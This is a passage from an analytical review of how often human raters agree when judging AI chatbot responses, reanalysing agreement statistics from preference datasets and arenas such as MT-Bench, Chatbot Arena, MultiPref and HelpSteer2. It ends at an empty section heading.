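The students' own scores and direct choices gave the same preference only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed on direct choices. They gave opposite preferences in 12% of cases, compared with 19% between two students. These rates don't measure test-retest agreement, because the task changed as well as the occasion.

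Comparisons that caused large disagreements in one format rarely did so in the other, with an overlap of about 25%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the format than on the responses. But inconsistent raters could produce the same pattern. With only two students per comparison, a large disagreement may reflect one hasty answer, which is unlikely to recur on the same comparison in the other format.

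The researchers also describe the data as high quality once they remove the largest disagreements, which raises kappa for direct choices from 0.40 to 0.64. But removing disagreements automatically raises agreement, so the higher kappa is weak evidence of the quality of the remaining judgments.

### Whether training uncovers a shared standard or creates one

Agreement rises when training helps raters notice things they would have cared about anyway, such as a false statement in a summary, but also when it teaches them a rule they would not have chosen themselves.

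*BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes labeler training in unusual detail. The team, at Peking University, built a dataset of answers to provocative questions to help make models safer. A data company supplied 70 crowdworkers from a pool of about 200. To qualify, each had to match the research team's answers on at least 90% of a test.

The company's inspectors reviewed every batch of work, and the researchers then checked at least 10% of each batch. The researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the judgments they checked. They rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

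Part of this rise came from a clearer task. At first, crowdworkers judged whether each answer was safe and ranked the answers in a single step. Crowdworkers and researchers disagreed about whether a false answer was harmful and how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control. The team then asked crowdworkers to check each answer for 14 kinds of harm before ranking the answers, and agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Ji and colleagues say the simpler questions helped crowdworkers understand what the researchers wanted.

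The guidelines also set rules on questions where thoughtful people could disagree. One example answer wrongly states that Ukraine held a presidential election on January 6, 2021. Crowdworkers had to mark it as safe because the error did not concern safety, law or morality. When they ranked answers for helpfulness, they had to ignore law and morality, so a more detailed plan for a crime counted as more helpful. Few people would come up with these rules by considering their own preferences. Ji and colleagues set the threshold at 90% partly because a stricter one might have introduced more of the research team's own biases.

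Crowdworkers agreed with each other much less than might be expected from the batch checks. In the larger version of the dataset, they agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62.4% on which answer was more helpful and 60.9% on which was more harmless. The last two rates are close to Anthropic's 63%, even though these crowdworkers were screened and checked far more.

Two things may explain the gap between these rates and the 88% to 92%. The research team was reviewing finished work, and reviewers may accept a judgment they would not have made themselves, just as translators left some planted errors in place. The answers may also have been hard to tell apart because one small model wrote all of them, at least in the first version of the dataset.

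The instructions for InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler who followed both sets of instructions could therefore prefer one response during training and the other during evaluation, while still agreeing with colleagues each time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligns a model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with human values in general.

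In the 2020 summary project, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some may have noticed a mistake they had missed, while others may have deferred to a colleague. Researchers could separate these explanations by pointing out the mistake to untrained raters, without saying how much it should matter, and seeing whether they change their choice. If they do, training has probably corrected an oversight. If they change only after learning the project's rules, their agreement depends on those rules.

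### Agreement in preference data from 2025 and 2026

Some newer agreement rates are higher. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students compared 300 pairs of Chinese-language responses, with a tie option. The three pairs of students agreed on 76.7%, 78.7% and 80.0% of comparisons.

Jin and colleagues contrast this with a range of 60% to 75% in earlier work, including the Anthropic and InstructGPT papers. That range combines agreement between researchers and crowdworkers with agreement between labelers, and it excludes the 77.3% for InstructGPT's second group. The new comparisons may also have been easier, because each pair came from two different models in a set of 65 that varied widely in size, and the researchers had selected responses that differed from one another. The three students also had similar backgrounds, as native Chinese speakers with research interests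 in computer science.

A stricter definition of agreement gives a lower rate. In the 2026 test of remembered user preferences, Lu and colleagues asked two raters to select every acceptable reply in each of 400 situations. The raters selected exactly the same set in 62.0% of situations. One difference anywhere in the set counts as a complete disagreement, so this figure is not directly comparable with 62% agreement on pairwise comparisons. If each situation had four replies, raters who had an 89% chance of agreeing on each one, independently of the others, would select the same set about 62% of the time.

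Other projects use agreement to decide which comparisons to keep. *MER 2026* (2026), an emotion recognition competition, collected 1,000 comparisons, each between two descriptions of the emotions in a video. Three annotators judged each pair and could declare a tie. The organizers kept only the 380 pairs with "consensus", without defining the term. Three people guessing at random among three options would produce a majority about 78% of the time, so the organizers must have required more than a simple majority or removed many pairs that annotators considered tied. Either way, the test leaves out most of the comparisons on which people were divided or indifferent, so a model's score on it probably overstates how well the model would predict preferences on all 1,000.

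## MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, where experts and users vote

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues at UC Berkeley and other universities introduced two chatbot comparison methods that later studies often copied.

MT-Bench is a fixed set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, math and roleplay. Six models answered them, from OpenAI's GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as an assistant. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The researchers call these voters experts because they expected them to be more skilled than average crowdworkers. The experts could declare a tie, but the researchers told them to do so sparingly. Many pairs received votes from two or more experts, so the researchers could measure inter-rater agreement directly.

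On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors write their own prompts and see answers from two unnamed models. They vote for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learn the models' names only after voting. The site does not pay or train them. It had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Arena reported more than 5 million in February 2026. Users can also choose which models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of its public leaderboard.

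Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so usually only one person judges a given pair of answers. Researchers therefore cannot measure how often people agree with each other or with themselves unless they ask someone to judge the same answers again.

### Two meanings of 81%

Zheng and colleagues report agreement between two experts with ties included and with ties dropped. The chance-corrected figures below assume random voters agree one third of the time with three options and half the time with two.

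| | First answer | Follow-up answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, ties included | 63% | 67% |
| Chance-corrected | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Agreement, ties dropped | 81% | 82% |
| Chance-corrected | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Correcting for chance narrows the gap between 63% and 81% only slightly, because dropping ties removes comparisons where at least one expert saw no clear winner.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, reanalyzed the 761 MT-Bench comparisons that had at least two human votes and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478. This is close to 0.45 but is a different statistic, because they treated a tie as lying between the two choices. A vote for a tie and a vote for one choice therefore count as a smaller disagreement than votes for opposite choices.

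They contrast this alpha with an "accuracy" of 0.827 between people, and attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance explains only part of the gap, because they define accuracy as agreement with the majority label, and each person's own vote counts toward that majority, which makes a match more likely.

With ties included, Zheng and colleagues report that one expert agrees with the majority on 81% of first answers and 83% of follow-ups. When there is no majority, they split the credit evenly, so two experts who disagree each count as half a match. Agreement of 63% between two experts then becomes 63 + 37/2 = 81.5%. The 81% for one expert against the majority is therefore the 63% figure under a more generous scoring rule. Two experts also agree on 81% of comparisons once ties are dropped, but this is a coincidence.

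The agreement rates also depend on which models the experts compared. LLaMA-13B won at most about 15% of its comparisons in any category, so many of the choices were easy. When Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, its agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. They don't report this breakdown for agreement between two people, but the pattern is probably similar, as it was for OpenAI's summary comparisons in 2020. If so, 81% overstates how often two people agree when the models are nearly equal in quality.

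### Experts who saw GPT-4's verdict

GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of non-tied votes, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. This can happen because a consistent judge can side with the majority when the experts disagree.

When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, the expert saw GPT-4's explanation and said whether it was reasonable and, if so, whether they wanted to change their vote. Experts found the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and wanted to change their vote in 34%. In 41%, they found it reasonable but kept their vote, presumably because they thought both verdicts were defensible.

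With ties included, GPT-4 and the experts differed on about 34% of votes. The experts wanted to change about 34% of those votes, or roughly 12% of all their votes.

This does not measure test-retest agreement, because the experts saw a counterargument before they reconsidered and may have deferred to it. Experts who already agreed with GPT-4 saw no argument for the other side, so the procedure could only move votes toward GPT-4's judgments. Zheng and colleagues do not state whether their agreement rates use the votes from before or after this step.

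### How much disagreement comes from ties

Two people can disagree by choosing opposite answers, or because one chooses an answer and the other declares a tie. For first answers, Zheng and colleagues list 721 comparisons between two experts' votes with ties included, and 479 in which both experts picked a side. The votes matched in about 454 of the 721 (63%) and about 388 of the 479 (81%), so around 66 of the matches were shared ties. Experts chose opposite answers in about 91 comparisons. In the remaining 176 or so, only one expert declared a tie, so about two thirds of the disagreements involved a tie.

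Two studies from 2026 show a similar pattern. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, asked six people to judge the same 120 pairs of answers and excluded the one who agreed least with the others. The other five reached an alpha of 0.47, almost the same as in the MT-Bench reanalysis. In 63% of disagreements between two of them, one had declared a tie and the other had not. When both picked a winner, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68.

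Some of that 63% would arise by chance. These five people declared ties 23% of the time. If they had voted at random, with ties at that rate and the remaining votes split evenly between the two answers, about 54% of their disagreements would have involved a tie. The high kappa when both people picked a side is stronger evidence.

In Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two researchers ranked AI-written research proposals on ten topics for qualities such as novelty and clarity, with ties allowed. The pairwise preferences derived from their rankings matched exactly in only 44% of cases. In another 46%, one researcher preferred one proposal and the other ranked the two as tied, which leaves 10% with opposite preferences.

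| Judgments | Same answer | Tie against choice | Opposite choices | Share of disagreements involving a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first answers | 63% | 24% | 13% | 66% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up answers | 67% | 21% | 12% | 63% |
| Students relabeling Anthropic's data | 59% | 22% | 19% | 54% |
| Ma and colleagues, research proposals | 44% | 46% | 10% | 82% |

Ma and colleagues count any result other than opposite preferences as "non-contradiction", and their two researchers had a non-contradiction rate of 90%. Frequent ties make a high rate easy to reach, because someone who declared every comparison a tie would never contradict anyone. Excluding ties would give agreement of at most 44 / (44 + 10) = 81%, and less if some of the exact matches were shared ties.

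When one person votes for a tie and another picks a winner, they may have noticed the same small difference and disagreed about whether it was large enough to matter, or one of them may have been guessing. The first case is a difference in strictness, like the one between the two Czech system developers in 2010. We can't tell which case applies from the votes alone, so agreement is an optimistic estimate when ties are dropped and a pessimistic one when they are included.

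*Ideation Arena* (2026) had experts compare AI-written research ideas. On 3,888 comparisons that at least two experts had judged, alpha was about 0.60, but pairwise agreement on overall quality was only 56.8%, or about 0.35 after correcting for chance with three options. The treatment of ties may also explain this gap, which is hard to explain unless most disagreements involved a tie and alpha counted those as partial agreement.

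### Arena users compared with experts

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had two UC Berkeley graduate students judge a random sample of battles (the site's term for comparisons) that users had already judged. The students did not know which models had written the answers. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and used search engines and other tools to check facts. Every battle in the sample paired GPT-4-Turbo with one of two other models. The paper mentions 160 battles, but its percentages suggest about 160 for each pairing.

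| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | User with first expert | User with second expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most disagreement between the experts to prompts with no single correct answer. They believe that users agreed less with the experts mainly because users made mistakes or missed factual errors. The Llama battles fit this explanation, since the experts agreed with each other 12 to 17 percentage points more often than users agreed with them. The GPT-3.5 battles fit it less well, because the second expert agreed with users slightly more often than with the first expert. Experts also have to guess what users wanted from their prompts.

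The agreement rates are less impressive given the strength of GPT-4-Turbo. The two experts preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9% of the Llama battles, and in 82.5% and 89.4% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo without reading anything would have matched each expert about that often, provided the experts declared few ties. The actual users matched the experts less often in all four cases.

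Cohen's kappa gives a similar result if the votes are recorded by model. Estimated from the published rates, again assuming few ties, it ranges from about −0.07 to 0.42 between users and experts. Between the two experts, it is about 0.51 for the Llama battles and 0.16 for the GPT-3.5 battles. These values measure whether people agreed on which battles the weaker model won. The check supports the claim that users recognize the stronger model overall, but it is weak evidence that they judge individual answers as experts would.

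### Later checks

On *BigCodeArena* (2025), users compare programs written by two models. Two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 conversations and judged it again. They agreed with the original users about as often (80.4% and 86.0% of the time) as with each other (83.2%, kappa 0.67). Being able to run the code may have raised agreement, since a crash is easier to notice than a false statement in a long answer.

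Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the Arena leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It argued that users reward impressive formatting over correct answers. The company sells human ratings, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The 52% figure is hard to compare with the 17% to 27% disagreement between Arena's users and experts without knowing how Surge AI treated ties.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of agreement in *SciArena*, a platform where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and compare two long answers with citations. The early voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The team sampled 400 of their comparisons. A second expert from a closely related field judged each one, and the original voters judged comparisons again after at least two weeks.

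| Field | Expert with expert | Same expert, two weeks or more later |
|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 82% | 94% |
| Healthcare | 87% | 91% |
| Humanities and social science | 78% | 96% |
| Engineering | 82% | 93% |
| Average | 82% | 94% |

On average, experts disagreed with themselves on 6% of comparisons and with each other on 18%. By the method used for the translation rankings, about one third of the disagreement between two experts would have arisen even if one expert had judged twice. The figure for the 2010 translation rankings was 71%. The gap between experts' disagreement with themselves and with each other is widest in the humanities and social sciences, but with only 100 comparisons per field, the differences between fields could be due to chance.

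Several features of the study probably raised these rates. Experts may have remembered some of the comparisons after two weeks. They also usually picked a winner. Ties and "both bad" made up 11% of votes on SciArena, compared with about 36% on Chatbot Arena up to August 2024. The results may therefore not apply to casual users asking everyday questions.

The SciArena researchers reviewed 133 votes from the wider public. They considered 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% acceptable but debatable, and 9.0% wrong. As with the batch checks for BeaverTails, reviewing someone else's judgment is more lenient than making a fresh one.

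### Standards that rise over time

Many Chatbot Arena users voted on the same pair of models more than once, though nobody asked them to judge the same answers twice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used these repeat votes in a study of 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They included only models that did not change during that time, such as dated releases.

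For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In fourteen pairs that users judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month.

During 2024, users voted "both are bad" steadily more often, but when they picked a winner, the stronger model's share of the votes showed no trend. Chen and colleagues conclude that users' standards rose as they got used to better models. When users' standards rise together, test-retest agreement on whether an answer is acceptable can fall without inter-rater agreement falling.

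Users wrote different prompts each time, so harder questions could explain some of the rise. Chen and colleagues found a similar trend after adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts, and among easy English prompts alone. They identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. Individuals could also change their choices while the average stays stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

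### Rankings built from inconsistent votes

A ranking can be more stable than the votes behind it. Suppose a model wins 80% of careful votes, and one fifth of users vote at random. It wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74% of all votes. Random votes shrink the margins between models, but with enough votes they leave the order unchanged. This fits the Arena check, where GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama in 81.2% of users' votes and 86.9% to 89.4% of experts' votes. *Ideation Arena* also found that its ranking barely changed when researchers used only half the experts (average rank correlation 0.98), although experts often disagreed about individual ideas.

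Random votes matter more when models have similar ratings, and biased votes do not cancel out. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, by Zhao, Rush and Goyal, shows that a leaderboard's rankings can become unreliable if 10% of votes come from careless users or from people trying to promote a model.

In February 2026, MIT News reported on a method for finding the votes that most affect a ranking. On one platform, removing two of more than 57,000 votes changed which model came first. On another, which had expert raters and better prompts, changing the top model required removing 83 of 2,575 votes. Because the researchers removed the most influential votes rather than random ones, the first result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied, not that those two votes were wrong.

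### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot companies also collect ratings inside their products, usually as a thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer. No company appears to have published inter-rater or test-retest agreement for these ratings. Normally only the user who received an answer rates it, and only once, so measuring either would require a separate study.

The published analyses address other questions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports the monthly share of thumbs-up ratings for Anthropic's Claude and warns that people who leave ratings are self-selected and may respond mostly to very good or very bad answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compared thumbs ratings in a tool for software developers with the sentiment of users' messages and found a correlation of about 0.5, based on only 32 ratings. This suggests that the ratings partly reflect users' satisfaction, but it does not show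 whether the same user would give the same rating again.

A thumbs down resembles a "both are bad" vote more than a choice between two answers, because the user has to decide whether an answer is good enough. If users' standards rise as they did on Chatbot Arena, the share of thumbs-up ratings could fall even if the model has not changed.

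## MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and why raters of one pair disagree

Several judgments of the same pair can give a rough indication of whether people are divided, which a single judgment cannot. If 70% of people prefer Response 1, four raters will all choose it 24% of the time, split three to one in its favor 41% of the time, and split evenly or favor Response 2 the other 35%.

Two large datasets have several judgments for every pair. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. *ResponseRank* defines the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Raters could call either response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie.

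For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three crowdworkers scored each response separately on a five-point scale. Two more scored it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness.

### How often raters split

Both datasets were first published with only combined labels. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained and released the individual judgments. They call a pair "diverging" if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had a strong preference. For HelpSteer2, they compared each rater's two scores and counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one.

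| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Form of judgment | Direct choice, ties allowed | Separate scores |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences both ways | 11% | 15% |

The difference between 39% and 24% probably exaggerates how much better HelpSteer2's raters agreed. Each extra rater makes disagreement on a pair more likely. If every rater independently picks the better response 85% of the time, three raters will disagree on 38% of pairs and four raters on 48%.

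Scoring each response separately also hides small preferences. HelpSteer2's raters both scored the two responses and chose between them directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) found a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that even the two experts rating a MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. If that figure is based on three possible outcomes (first better, tie, second better), chance-corrected agreement is about 0.25, well below the 0.45 for experts on MT-Bench.

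### Ten causes in four classes

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
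| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one example of an unclear request, a user asked a model to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. One response described itself as robust and scalable. The other displayed the program's command prompt and asked what to do next. Each response fits a reasonable reading of the request, and a rater's choice depends on which reading they had in mind.

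Differences in response length led raters to disagree when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the question in 356 words, and the other explained in 53 words that it depends on the person.

One disagreement involved a refusal. A user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response declined, while the other called the question fascinating and discussed it. Raters who saw the request as harmless fiction would judge these responses differently from raters who saw it as risky.

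In an example of errors, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a group in number theory, meaning an element whose powers produce every member of the group. One response proposed the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A rater who did not know this could easily prefer that response.

The frequencies depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, whereas most of HelpSteer2's come from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which may be why its column has no safety refusals. The samples were also small. Even if the table counts all 150 pairs from a dataset, a frequency of 38% would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

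The three researchers often attributed the same disagreement to different causes. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

### Whether the disagreements reflect taste

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of disagreements. They infer that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than error, so developers should not treat a dissenting judgment as noise. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, argue similarly that qualified raters differ systematically in how they define a problem, interpret evidence and apply their values.

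The examples support part of this inference, since some prompts do have two good answers. But the researchers assigned the causes knowing that raters had disagreed, and they did not label pairs on which raters agreed. Many of those pairs probably also contain one long and one short response. If length differs in 40% of them, then a length difference in 38% to 44% of the diverging pairs is little evidence that length caused the disagreement.

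Random error could also produce this many divided pairs. Four raters with identical tastes who each choose the wrong response by mistake 15% of the time would be divided on 48% of pairs. That figure is not directly comparable with MultiPref's 39%, which also requires one strong preference, but it shows that frequent splits alone are not evidence of different tastes.

No rater in either dataset judged the same pair twice using the same method, so the data cannot be used to distinguish a stable preference from a choice the rater might have reversed on another occasion. If raters' inconsistency with themselves accounted for as much of the disagreement in MultiPref as it did in the 2010 translation rankings (71%), most of that disagreement would not reflect lasting differences between people, even where the researchers correctly identified what raters were weighing.

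In HelpSteer2, average helpfulness scores correlate at 0.94 with average correctness scores, but at only 0.06 with average verbosity scores. Raters who disagreed about helpfulness may therefore also have disagreed about correctness, which is not a matter of taste. However, the high correlation may also arise because raters who like a response score it highly on everything. The low correlation with verbosity doesn't rule out strong tastes about length, because raters who like long answers and raters who like short ones would cancel each other out.

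### Hesitation while reading

Reading behavior gives indirect evidence about whether raters were sure of their choices. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 crowdworkers judged 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people per comparison. The text stayed blurred until the reader moved the cursor over it, so mouse movements could substitute for eye tracking.

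Alpha was 0.25, which corresponds to about 62% agreement when both choices are equally common. The crowdworkers matched the choice in the original dataset 59% of the time.

Raters went back to a section they had already left in 54% of trials, most often to the response they ended up choosing. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, but going back and forth between the two responses was more common among raters who disagreed. Since going back and forth is a kind of re-reading, the link between re-reading and agreement probably comes from another kind, such as a final check. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen response last.

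Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. This suggests that some of them were unsure, which fits a momentary choice better than a stable preference. But people can also hesitate when the response they find more accurate is less pleasant to read. The differences were small, and the significance tests appear to treat pairs of raters as independent even though the same people appear in several pairs.

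Raters skipped more words toward the end of a response, especially one they rejected, so they could miss a mistake late in a long answer. If one rater noticed the mistake and another did not, a researcher might later attribute their disagreement to the answer's length.

### Experts, crowdworkers and countries

If disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, some of it might come from differences between groups of raters. Jha tested this on the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

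Four interchangeable raters could produce a similar result. If each picked the better response 82% of the time, two arbitrary teams of two would choose opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where both teams were unanimous. A better test would take all the pairs that split the raters two against two and count how often both experts opposed both crowdworkers. If the groups did not differ, this should happen in one third of the splits, because four people can be divided into two teams of two in three ways. Jha does not report this share.

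The six models ranked in the same order under either group's labels. But win rates shifted by about two percentage points between the groups, and Jha estimates that a shift of this size would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time.

Experts and crowdworkers also disagreed about as often when comparing closely matched models (48%) as when comparing the most unequal ones (51%). In MT-Bench, by contrast, GPT-4 agreed with people far more often when the models were unequal. This may be because MultiPref's best and worst models were only about 20 points apart in win rate.

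Researchers could use Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, to test whether people in different countries agree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. For the dataset, 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four responses, and at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. The paper does not report an agreement rate, but it includes a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries.

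Each person in the survey saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four responses. Three of the responses expressed different values, such as tradition or individual choice, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama model. People's average choices varied widely within each of the five countries, but the overall patterns were similar across countries.

Part of the variation within countries may be due to chance. The main analysis excludes default answers, which Americans picked 61% of the time. About 70% of the prompts tested the two value dimensions in the analysis, so if these prompts were split evenly between the two, an American's score on each dimension is based on about three choices. Averages of so few choices would vary widely even if people chose at random.

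The rate at which people chose the default answer ranged from 61% in the United States to 35% in India. These rates set a minimum for how often two people in the same country who saw the same prompt agreed on average. The minimum is 0.61² + 3 × 0.13² = 42% for the United States and 26% for India, compared with 25% expected by chance. Actual agreement could be much higher in both countries, and translation may have affected how appealing the default answer was.

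The survey also suggests that ordinary preference data can understate how much people differ. When the researchers had 21 models answer the same prompts in English, the answers matched the values of only 41% of people. Raters can't show that they prefer a religious answer to a secular one if every response is secular. For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore asked a model to write responses that represented diverse values.

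### Agreement after removing outliers

HelpSteer2, by contrast, removed much of the disagreement. For the scores, it clarified the instructions, excluded raters who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest of up to five judgments. It then dropped pairs on which those three still differed by more than two points. For the direct choices, it also dropped pairs with an average preference near zero.

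| Stage | Helpfulness scores, weighted kappa | Direct choices, weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Before removals | 0.465 | 0.489 |
| After better instructions and checks, with the closest three kept | 0.706 | not reported |
| After dropping pairs with a wide spread | 0.791 | 0.843 |
| After dropping averages near zero | not applied | 0.878 |

Better instructions may explain part of the first increase for scores. The increase for direct choices comes entirely from removing judgments, since all the figures describe the same collected data. Wang and colleagues take this increase as a sign of good reliability, but the filtering would raise agreement even among random choices. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would match, so keeping the three closest judgments would give perfect agreement on every pair. Filtering also raises agreement on a finer scale,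 but by less.

The accuracy of a reward model trained on the data is better evidence of the data's quality. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response, a Llama model scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's data. But HelpSteer2 also had newer responses and different prompts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of removing outliers. A similar step did not help OpenAI's reward model in 2020.

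HelpSteer2 excludes about half of all individual scores from its published data, though it acknowledges that some differences reflect personal preference. The filtered data therefore understate disagreement, which is why the individual judgments matter.

### Reward models that predict a range of opinion

A standard reward model can give two responses equal scores either because all raters find them equally good or because half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Training on majority labels discards even more information about disagreement, since a three-to-one split gets the same label as a unanimous choice.

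Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard reward models give two responses closer rewards when people disagree about which is better. For a model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap between the two rewards was 1.57 on pairs where raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 on diverging pairs. It was 1.34 on pairs with strong preferences both ways and 0.86 where most raters saw a tie. The researchers describe the gaps on agreed and diverging pairs as similar. The gap was 15% to 22% smaller when raters were divided, but the model still gave one response a clearly higher reward.

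They then trained models to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, with a mean and a standard deviation. If two rewards differ by less than 0.5, the predicted judgment is a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong one. Training adjusts the distributions until the predicted share of each judgment matches the raters' actual share.

A single score cannot distinguish between two cases that both have an average difference of zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts ties 68% of the time and almost no strong preferences. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts ties 20% of the time and strong preferences 45% of the time, split between the two responses.

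The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each model identified diverging pairs. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more likely to divide people than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Model | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
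| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved on the standard one by about 0.16 in each dataset. On MultiPref, it picked the response that raters preferred about 66% of the time, as often as the standard model did. But with an AUROC of 0.615, it still ranks the two pairs wrongly almost four times in ten. Success at this task would not prove that disagreement reflects taste, because a model could learn which pairs are so close that everyone guesses.

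LLM judges had the same difficulty as standard reward models. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where raters disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. When raters were divided over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge favored compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A model designed to refuse whenever some people see a risk would therefore lose points for following its policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general tests of ability.

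Other researchers use the split between raters as the training target. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) converts raters' votes into the fraction who chose each response. If four raters must each choose one of the two responses, this fraction can take only five values, so it is a rough estimate of how a larger group would split.

Li and colleagues trained LLM judges to predict such fractions. Judges trained on 50,000 pairs with one label each predicted the fractions more accurately than judges trained on the same number of labels spread over 5,000 pairs, with ten labels each. The training methods also differed, so the number of pairs may not fully explain the result. The labels came from a language model playing randomly chosen personas, and the researchers still needed ten labels per pair to check the predictions.

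## Experts comparing research reports and professional work

In two large projects, pairs of careful experts agreed only about 71% of the time, no more often than OpenAI's hired labelers, who agreed 72% to 77% of the time. This suggests that haste and lack of knowledge don't cause most of the disagreement among crowdworkers and chatbot users, who often judge answers quickly and on subjects they may not know well.

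That comparison is rough because the experts judged longer and more difficult work. Studies that gave the same material to different kinds of raters are better evidence on the effect of expertise, but their results are mixed. In the 2010 translation rankings, the main raters agreed with each other much more than the crowdworkers did, but this may be more because they paid closer attention than because they knew more. In the check of Chatbot Arena votes, the two graduate students agreed with each other more than with users in one set of battles, but not consistently in the other.

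### Over an hour per comparison

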